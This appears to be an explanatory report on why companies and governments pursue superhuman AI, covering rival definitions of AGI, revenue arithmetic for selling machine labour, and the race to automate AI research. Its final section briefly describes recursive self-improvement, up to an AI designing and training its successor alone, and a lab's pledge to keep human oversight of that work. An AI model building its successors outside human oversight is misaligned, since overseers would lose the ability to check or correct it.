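# Why corporations and governments pursue superhuman AI and what they expect to gain

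## What superhuman AI means and who is building it

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most or all mental work, rather than at a single task such as chess. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. They and their backers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the attempt, and officials in Washington describe it as a race the United States must win. The builders say their reasons include curing diseases and keeping the technology out of worse hands. Others suspect simpler motives, such as replacing paid workers or impressing investors. Knowing the builders' actual motives would help predict how they will behave if the work turns out to be dangerous or unprofitable.

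Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable people can. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Nobody has the authority to set either definition. When Meta reorganised its AI work around superintelligence in June 2025, Fortune (2025) pointed out that the word had no agreed formal definition and that AGI was vague too.

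*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the London lab DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. For years only a small circle of enthusiasts used the phrase. It now appears in contracts and corporate missions, and the companies that use it mean noticeably different things by it.

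### Four definitions

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Employers would have reason to use such a system instead of hiring a person for most jobs, so the definition describes something with commercial value. The wording need not reflect greed, since OpenAI was still purely a non-profit when it adopted it, and what people will pay for is a fair rough guide to what they find useful. But a lab mainly interested in how minds work would be unlikely to have chosen it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

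OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its biggest early corporate backer, tied AGI to money even more directly. For years, the contract had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The charter's wording was too loose to settle a dispute between the two companies. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, they had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they gave an independent expert panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause. The profit definition mattered because Microsoft's commercial rights depended on it,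 but it is easy to read too much into the $100 billion figure. Microsoft stood to lose a great deal from an early declaration, so it had good reason to want a high threshold that could be checked against financial accounts.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, compare AI with people using psychology rather than wages. They divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. A tester would give the AI system a set of private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate what share of the people the system beats. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone.

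The threshold varies even within one lab. An earlier DeepMind scheme, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, compared AI with *skilled* adults. "Competent" AGI had to reach their 50th percentile on most tasks, "Expert" the 90th, and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" had to beat everyone. Beating the median skilled adult is much harder than beating the median adult.

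Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, skips AGI and aims directly for superintelligence. *The Future is for Everyone*, a 2026 statement in Mark Zuckerberg's voice, describes superintelligence only as "beyond human capacity", with no threshold or test. Zuckerberg defines its purpose more carefully. He wants it to serve invention first and automation second, and to reach every individual as a personal agent, whereas most other labs build for companies and governments. He says he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. His focus on individuals is a philosophy, but it also fits Meta's market of billions of individual users.

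Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, gave China's fullest official definition of superhuman AI in a September 2025 speech, which Wang (2025) published in English in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*. Wu defined AGI as having general human-level cognition, and artificial superintelligence as going beyond human ability and improving itself. He described three stages of development, in which AI first learns from human text, then uses tools to act in the world, and finally gathers raw data from the world and retrains itself. Of the four companies, only Alibaba includes self-improvement in its definition of superintelligence. Wu expected AGI to take over as much as 80% of people's routine tasks, which Geopolitechs' summary, *Alibaba CEO* (2025), presents as the goal of AGI. He also called tokens, the units in which AI companies meter their output, the new electricity,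 which Alibaba would help supply.

Because these definitions differ, a system could excel at every one of DeepMind's cognitive tests and still not meet OpenAI's definition, because it could not be trusted to work alone for a week. A system that met OpenAI's definition could fall well short of the AGI described in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) has a table of rival definitions. One of them, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, requires success at three of five set tasks, including Steve Wozniak's test of making a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. An executive who announces that AGI is two years away could be using any of these definitions.

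### How near the goal is

Superhuman AI is no longer a remote prospect. The strongest models of December 2026 work as agents, planning and carrying out long jobs with software tools, alone or in large teams. They often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading labs. But they still state falsehoods confidently, and their developers' methods for making them follow instructions are imperfect. Older measurements show how fast models have improved. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which sets the bar at a well-educated adult, scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, at 57%, with long-term memory the largest gap. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across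 most relevant fields could come as early as 2026, a prediction many people dismissed. Whether today's models qualify as AGI depends a good deal on the definition.

### Who is building it

Most of the companies in the table below are frontier labs, which train the most capable general models of their day. Two of the companies are public benefit corporations, a type of US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

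| Actor | Owner and legal form | When it first named the goal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under the control of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation; Microsoft is a major shareholder | 2018 (AGI) |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026; its founders hold 50.1% of most shareholder votes | Neither term is in its stated purpose; its chief executive described "powerful AI" in 2024 |
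| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a public company | 2010, when DeepMind began (AGI) |
| Meta | Public company; Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | 2024 (general intelligence), 2025 (superintelligence) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a public company since June 2026; Elon Musk holds about 84% of the votes | 2023 (AGI) |
| Microsoft | Public company with no controlling shareholder | 2025 on its own account; through OpenAI from 2019 |
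| Alibaba | Chinese public company | 2025 (AGI and superintelligence) |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company that grew out of its founder's hedge fund | 2023 (AGI) |
| US government | State | A commission proposed an AGI programme to Congress in 2024 |
| Chinese government | State | Its 2025 "AI Plus" plan does not rest on AGI |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, commits the company to developing "advanced AI" responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit, but doesn't specify how advanced. Microsoft started late partly because of its contract with OpenAI. It announced only in October 2025 that it could now pursue AGI independently of OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025).

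It is harder to tell whether governments are pursuing AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 urged Congress to fund an AGI effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, and to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. But a race in AI is not necessarily a race to AGI. As for China, Wang quotes the analyst Matt Sheehan, who found that the national AI Plus plan focuses on using roughly today's AI. Wang describes a "faith gap" among Chinese technologists, who use the word AGI all the time without believing in it, and thought Wu's speech was a real departure for a large Chinese company. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University disputed that China cares only about applications. Toner said some researchers and parts of the government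 have wanted AGI for a long time, although the companies that shared the interest were mostly smaller ones like DeepSeek.

### Four kinds of evidence about motive

Outsiders can only infer the builders' motives from what the builders say in public, disclose under threat of legal liability, spend money on, and choose when two of their aims conflict.

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to produce, but they can change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the safety language from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, was the first to notice the change and took it as a sign that profit was winning out over safety. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on), made on relatively small revenue, to a belief in universal prosperity.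 The Decoder observed that the principles also serve to justify OpenAI's more unusual business moves. It added that Altman wants to keep power over superintelligence from concentrating in a few companies, yet does not propose a field of many competing providers as the way to do it. These observations don't show that Altman is insincere, but an insincere executive could have published much the same text.

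A prospectus is different, because investors can sue over a misleading one. The news site The State of AI argued that for five years Anthropic could talk about human extinction with little downside and some commercial benefit, since candour about the danger set its brand apart. Once the same danger becomes a risk factor in a share offering, management is making a legal representation. But lawyers draft these documents defensively, and a company selling shares wants to look normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, found a great deal of boilerplate and only brief mention of existential risk. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company warns it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. This second finding deserves more weight than speeches, because the company is telling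 investors what it thinks it must do to survive. Such evidence isn't available for every company. OpenAI had filed only a confidential draft by June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and DeepSeek has no public shareholders to inform.

A company's spending on data centres is more reliable evidence that it expects to gain something from them than its public statements are, because it can't spend the same money elsewhere. The spending doesn't show what the company expects to gain, since the same chips can automate office work, search for drugs, or keep a rival from catching up. Headline figures also mix money spent with money promised. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute but had not yet spent most of the cash it had raised.

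The best evidence of a company's motives comes from choices between two things it says it wants, such as turning down a lucrative contract on principle or holding back a finished model, because these force it to rank its aims. Such choices are rare, and the aims often conflict less than they seem to. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Zuckerberg, who had championed releasing AI models for anyone to download, wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released because of the risks of superintelligence. That may be the reason, but a purely commercial firm would also keep a valuable model to itself, so the decision doesn't show whether safety or profit motivated it.

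### Why one company can have several motives

OpenAI's beginnings suggest that these companies can have more than one motive, though much of the argument about what drives them assumes a single one. OpenAI's backers committed $1 billion to the non-profit lab in December 2015. According to Higginbotham (2015), in *Here's Why Elon Musk and Everyone Else Is Betting Big on AI*, the analyst Ben Thompson noted that the announcement could be read as a manifesto or as a recruiting advertisement. It could easily have been both. Google and Facebook were hiring the best researchers, and a newcomer could offer them a promise of openness and public benefit. An idealist or a shrewd recruiter would have made the same promise, so the wording alone doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

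People in the same company can also want different things from the same project. Wang cites Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* on the three founders of DeepMind. Legg moved in circles that hoped to merge people with AGI, Mustafa Suleyman wanted to solve social problems, and Demis Hassabis wanted to make fundamental discoveries about the universe. Investors don't need to share any of these hopes. The Decoder reported that since the April 2026 contract, Microsoft has profited from OpenAI mainly as a large shareholder. Microsoft therefore has a reason to want OpenAI to be valuable, whatever it thinks of AGI.

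Anthropic is an example of how much these groups can differ. Before its share offering, one of its researchers quit with a warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The company then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day, so an employee may be frightened of the technology and also rich because of it. The people who bought ordinary shares in November have a claim on the profits but do not decide the company's aims. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold a special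 share with just over half of the votes on most other matters.

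## The commercial case for selling machine labour

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November were paying for a stake in a market that hardly exists yet. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that the company was preparing to value this market at more than $30 trillion a year. A total addressable market is the annual revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Anthropic reportedly based its figure on all the work AI models could do, rather than on what businesses now spend on software.

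### From technology budgets to wages

Most of what people buy is, directly or indirectly, somebody's work. Software companies have mostly sold tools that help workers, so they compete for the small part of a company's budget spent on technology. A standard seat on Anthropic's plan for office teams costs $20 a month, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. That comes to $240 a year, less than 1% of most American salaries. AI that did the employee's whole job would compete for the salary. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan that the market for such a product is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

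Opponents of AGI describe the commercial gain in much the same way. Keep the Future Human, an essay against building AGI, argues that nobody will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that a company will gladly pay that much to replace a worker. It adds that most companies and investors avoid saying so in public, though this is less true now that companies cite the labour market in pitches to shareholders. The claim about tools also looks doubtful. US executives in a survey summarised by Orrell (2026) in *The Daily Scrape* expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. Executives in the wider survey said AI had caused almost no net change in employment over the previous three years, so companies seem willing to spend substantial sums on AI that works alongside their staff.

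Anthropic's customers already pay for its models much as they would pay for labour. According to Sacra, usage charges brought in 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. An agent fixing a software fault calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, edits them and runs tests, and the customer pays for every call. A customer that hands over twice as much work pays roughly twice as much, even if no more of its employees use the product. Customers can also stop whenever they like, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called this revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

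### The arithmetic

World output is about $120 trillion a year, in Nolan's figures. Suppose workers receive half of it, a round number close to the usual estimates. Labour then earns $60 trillion, and the possible sales of AI labour are:

annual sales = labour income × share of work replaced × price of AI as a fraction of the wage

If AI takes over 10% of that work at a quarter of the wage, sales come to $60 trillion × 0.10 × 0.25, or $1.5 trillion a year. The other rows use different assumptions.

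| Case | Labour income | Work replaced | Price relative to wage | Annual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $60 trillion | 10% | 25% | $1.5 trillion |
| Workers receive 60% of output | $72 trillion | 10% | 25% | $1.8 trillion |
| AI replaces very little | $60 trillion | 1% | 25% | $150 billion |
| Competition drives the price down | $60 trillion | 10% | 5% | $300 billion |
| AI replaces every job that people could do remotely | $60 trillion | 46% | 25% | $6.9 trillion |
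| Anthropic's $30 trillion market | $60 trillion | 50% | 100% | $30 trillion |

*Why are people building AI systems?* (Jones, 2024) gives 46% as the share of US wages that goes to jobs people could do entirely remotely. The global share is probably lower, since poorer countries have fewer desk jobs.

The result depends far more on the amount of work replaced and the price than on labour's share of output, which hardly affects it. The figures for work replaced and price could each be wrong by a factor of ten. Jones assumed that AI companies would capture 25% of the value their products add, and called the number a "finger in the air estimate". An employer won't normally pay more for AI than for a person who does the same work equally well, so the wage sets an upper limit on the price. The cost of running the model sets a lower limit, and competition between several good models would push the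 price towards it. Brunicki warned that cheaper models built on open-source systems could push Anthropic's prices down in this way.

A low price could also enlarge the market. As Jones points out, no company can hire an experienced software engineer at the minimum wage, but it might be able to rent an AI one for that much. If the price of some kind of work fell to a quarter of its current level and buyers then wanted more than four times as much of it, they would spend more on it in total. How much more they would want depends on the work. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* concludes "probably a lot", though perhaps not the kinds that have made money so far. A business seems less likely to want four times as many tax returns.

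Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion figure absurd because the entire US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. The US economy is a poor comparison for a worldwide market, but he is right to be suspicious. To reach $30 trillion, AI would have to do half the world's paid work at full human wages, and at that price employers would save nothing by switching. The commercial case can hold with far less revenue. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July 2026, based on their sales at the time. That is less than 0.2% of the $60 trillion the world pays its workers. An investor who thinks AI will eventually earn 2% of that total already expects the industry to grow more than tenfold.

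### What ability beyond the human level adds

Even an AI that was only as good as a human employee would have a commercial advantage, because it can be copied. A hospital that wants a second specialist has to find another person with years of training, whereas an AI developer pays to train a model once, and each further copy costs only the computing it uses. A copy that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, about as much as four full-time employees. Sacra reports that in September 2026, about 950 copies of Claude searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unclear. That is about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years for one person working full-time, although an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a biologist's.

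AI companies can also charge for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates output up to 2.5 times as fast for double the normal price. The model is no more capable in this mode, so Anthropic must expect some customers to pay for speed alone. Insurers might be among them, since Sacra cites a report by the consulting firm PwC of an underwriting process that went from ten weeks to ten days.

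Human wages limit what buyers will pay for AI to do ordinary work, but not what they will pay for work that no person could do. A buyer might pay up to the full value of a drug that no team of chemists could have designed. This is the best commercial reason to aim for superhuman AI rather than just a cheaper substitute for office workers, and Anthropic's announcement has some early examples. Its engineers used the new model to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Few customers pay for black-hole physics, however, and Sacra notes that Anthropic has yet to disclose significant revenue from scientific research, where progress still depends on the speed of laboratory work and clinical trials. So far, most of the money comes from things people could already do, above all writing software.

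### Why buyers pay more for the best model

Small differences in reliability become large ones over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82%. The buyer also has to pay someone to fix the failures. If each repair costs $60, a model that costs $8 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time is cheaper overall than one that costs $2 and succeeds 60% of the time, because the average total is $14 rather than $26.

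A model can cost more per token and still be cheaper per task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, compares two of the company's models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but it averaged $6.72 a task at its "high" effort setting, against $12.82 for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Their scores were almost identical, but Opus 5.5, the weaker model, needed much more processing to reach its score.

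The most capable model isn't always the best value. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and did worse than at a cheaper setting, and Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work. When Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on tasks in Rails, a common system for building websites, the top two scored 92%. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 90%, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for the most capable models when the work is routine.

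As older and cheaper models catch up on a kind of work, the price of that work falls, so a lab that wants high prices must sell work those models can't do yet. Customers can also switch easily. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to its models temporarily being worse relative to their rivals, though he allows that summer may have hurt sales too. Anthropic also cut prices, which it estimates cost about $600 million, but without the cuts growth would still have been only about 52%. One bad quarter is weak evidence, but even an executive who thought AGI was a fantasy would have much the same reason to build a better model every few months.

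### Whether AI now does paid work

The Remote Labor Index is the test closest to the commercial claim. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, which is an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. The AI has to deliver the finished work for each project. Human judges compare it with a paid professional's version, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

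The scores have risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The launch score comes from Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), and the July score from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model. Part of the July improvement may be due to better software around the models, which the testers also upgraded. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports the November score from Anthropic's comparison, which had Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. Hinchcliffe warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI could take, because the projects are a selected sample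 and employment involves much more than finishing them. In practice, a client who can't tell in advance which projects will go wrong also has to check them all.

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests smaller pieces of work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and other professionals compared the AI's attempt with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert on almost half the tasks. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index managed 2.5%. Much of that gap reflects the difference between helping with a job and doing all of it, and models have since closed a good part of it.

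When AI does succeed, it is very cheap. In Kryukov and Petrov's test, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at Rails tasks, taking a median of 5.4 minutes. The total cost was $75, or about $1.30 per success. A programmer paid $60 an hour earns $1.30 in 78 seconds. On FrontierCode, where Fable 5.2's reported score is 49.1%, each acceptable change costs roughly $14 in computing, about what the same programmer earns in a quarter of an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the person who sets the task and reviews the result, which may well be larger.

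Customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sacra's account of the company's disclosures says that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The large customers averaged about $2.2 million each, perhaps the cost of a dozen American software engineers. A few very large customers raise that average, since the five biggest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Sacra also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, which companies rarely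 do with a product they are only trying out.

These sales don't show that customers paid for them by spending less on wages. Some of the customers are software companies that build Claude into their own products. Surveys have found few employers replacing workers with AI so far. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 14% of respondents said AI had shrunk their workforce and two-thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32% had expected it to shrink.

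Job advertisements may show an effect of AI sooner than staff numbers, because a company can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured how closely the share prices of US companies moved with weekly use of AI agents, then examined 34.8 million of their job postings. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference once Tsyvinski accounted for agents, which fits the idea that AI competes for money spent on wages when it can carry out work rather than only answer questions. The effect is small, and share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, though Tsyvinski checked the results against what companies said about AI in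 filings and earnings calls.

### Other ways to make money from AI

Several of the biggest spenders could do well out of AI without replacing anyone.

| Company | Main ways AI earns or protects revenue | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage charges, subscriptions | Mostly businesses |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, usage charges, advertising | Consumers, businesses, advertisers |
| Meta | Advertising | Advertisers |
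| Google | Search advertising, cloud rental, subscriptions | Advertisers, businesses, consumers |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Cloud rental, resale of other companies' models | Businesses, including AI labs |

OpenAI has the largest consumer audience, with more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week in August 2026. Many of them pay nothing, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of advertisements. The promise cost it little revenue because its audience was small. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. Meta already makes most of its money from advertising. Better AI can help it choose what to show people and keep them on its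 services longer, and a personal agent that knew what its user wanted would be valuable to advertisers.

Google would need a first-rate assistant to protect its search advertising even if the assistant earned nothing itself, because people who ask a chatbot a question may never see the advertisements beside Google's search results. It can distribute Gemini through Search, Android and Chrome, and it runs the model on chips it designs. Google also gains when customers choose Anthropic, a competitor, because it owns part of the company and rents it computing power.

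Amazon, Google and Microsoft can sell computing to whichever AI lab is ahead, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. This business doesn't depend on AGI, though they would rent out far more computing if AI took over a large part of the world's office work.

These plans explain much of the spending on AI in general, but none of them requires superhuman AI. A company that wanted only to sell advertisements or protect a search engine could stop at a very good assistant, provided its rivals stopped too. The prospect of selling labour gives a company a reason to keep going even if its rivals stop.

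### Who would be left to buy

An old objection to mass automation is that workers are also customers. If they lost their wages to AI, they could no longer buy what the automated companies produced, and the market for machine labour would collapse.

Economists usually reply that the money doesn't disappear. In the starting case above, employers replace $6 trillion of wages with $1.5 trillion of AI and save $4.5 trillion. They can keep the savings as profit, pay their remaining staff more or charge their customers less, and in each case somebody has the money to spend. The AI companies pass much of their $1.5 trillion to chipmakers, builders, power companies and shareholders. If the economy produces as much as before, total income doesn't change, but different people receive it. Shareholders tend to save more of their income than workers do, so spending could still fall short, and governments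 and central banks would have to make up the difference.

Economists also point out that the amount of work is not fixed. Earlier machines destroyed occupations, while rising incomes created others. This argument applies less well to AGI than it did to the power loom, because an AI that can do most cognitive work could also do most of the new cognitive jobs. There would still be work for people, since computing power is limited and its owners would use it where it earned the most, but that work might not pay a living wage.

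In *An economist’s case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, Newton interviewed the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, who argues that the useful policy tools are already familiar: better unemployment insurance and healthcare, help for people who need to move for work, and a higher estate tax. Edwards thinks the obstacle is political will. There is little sign of a jobs crisis yet. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 from the previous month.

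Even if the objection is right about the economy as a whole, it gives no single company a reason to hold back. An insurer that replaces its claims staff keeps all the savings, and those employees were only a tiny fraction of its policyholders. Other businesses bear almost all of the lost spending, and they are making the same calculation about their own staff.

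## The case for getting there first by automating AI research

Many people at the frontier labs expect automating AI research to decide which lab wins, because each better model would also be a better researcher to work on the next one. Automating other work, such as an insurer's claims department, earns a lab a fee but doesn't improve its models in this way. This expectation also explains why the labs want to reach superhuman AI first, rather than let a rival pay to develop it and then copy the result.

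### How the loop would work

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and keeping a huge cluster of chips running, and research, which is deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Most progress comes from small changes. Researchers adjust the training data or some detail of the design, train a small model, check whether it did better and keep the changes that helped. An AI agent that can write the code and run the experiments lets the same staff test many more changes. Some of those changes produce a better model, which can do more of the work of building its successor. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, and it ranges from agents that speed up human researchers to an AI that designs and trains its successor alone.

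Every lab can do this, so the loop alone doesn't favour any of them. The argument for being first is that the lab with the best model also has the best research assistant, so it improves fastest and rivals with weaker assistants fall further behind every month. A carmaker doesn't get better engineers by launching the best electric car, but an AI lab might get better AI researchers by building the best model. That would give it an unusually strong first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting benefit from reaching a capability before rivals do.

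Anthropic has told investors something like this since 2023. In a pitch deck from that year that TechCrunch obtained, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Anthropic now calls the complete version "closing the loop", and Mowshowitz found this business plan at the core of its prospectus.

*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes an amendment of 2 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had failed in the past to notice promptly when its research sped up, and might fail again. The company also said it did not intend to have Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. On 10 November it said it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, judging by the models it expected to build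 rather than the ones it had. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Few companies would choose to advertise that they had missed what was happening in their own laboratories, although a prospectus is partly an advertisement and its warnings can also be boasts.

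In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

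### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a rival always reaches the leader's present level six months later. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage at any moment is

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A six-month lead makes a developer's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months.

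These rates are plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's capability by how long people take to do the software tasks that it completes about half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, this task length used to double every seven months and has recently doubled about every four. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent figure closer to three and a half months.

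| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a 6-month lead | Advantage from a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 times |

When a rival's agents can manage a ten-hour job, the agents of a leader six months ahead can manage a 14-hour job at the slowest rate of progress and a 40-hour job, a full working week, at the fastest.

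The leader's advantage grows only while progress is speeding up. If the doubling time stays constant, so does the advantage, however fast progress is. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it builds an AI that doubles the pace of its research, and the rival builds an equally good one six months later. In those six months, the leader makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace and the rival makes half a year's worth, so the lead grows from six months to twelve, measured at the old pace.

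The rival will still reach the leader's present level in six months, though. For the lead to grow beyond six months, the leader needs an advantage that the rival can't get by waiting. The strongest versions of the argument for being first depend on such an advantage, which speed alone doesn't provide.

### Whether AI has sped up the research

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company also tests how much faster each new model can make a small training program run. In these tests, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

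In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, although the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

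In both cases, people chose the problem and the measure of success, and models are much weaker at that part of the job. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and had models suggest what to do next. A second model, which was given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

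Speeding up one part of a job also has limited value if the other parts stay slow. Suppose that coding and running experiments take up 80% of a project, and AI makes them ten times as fast. The project then takes 28% of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if this work took no time, the project could go at most five times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

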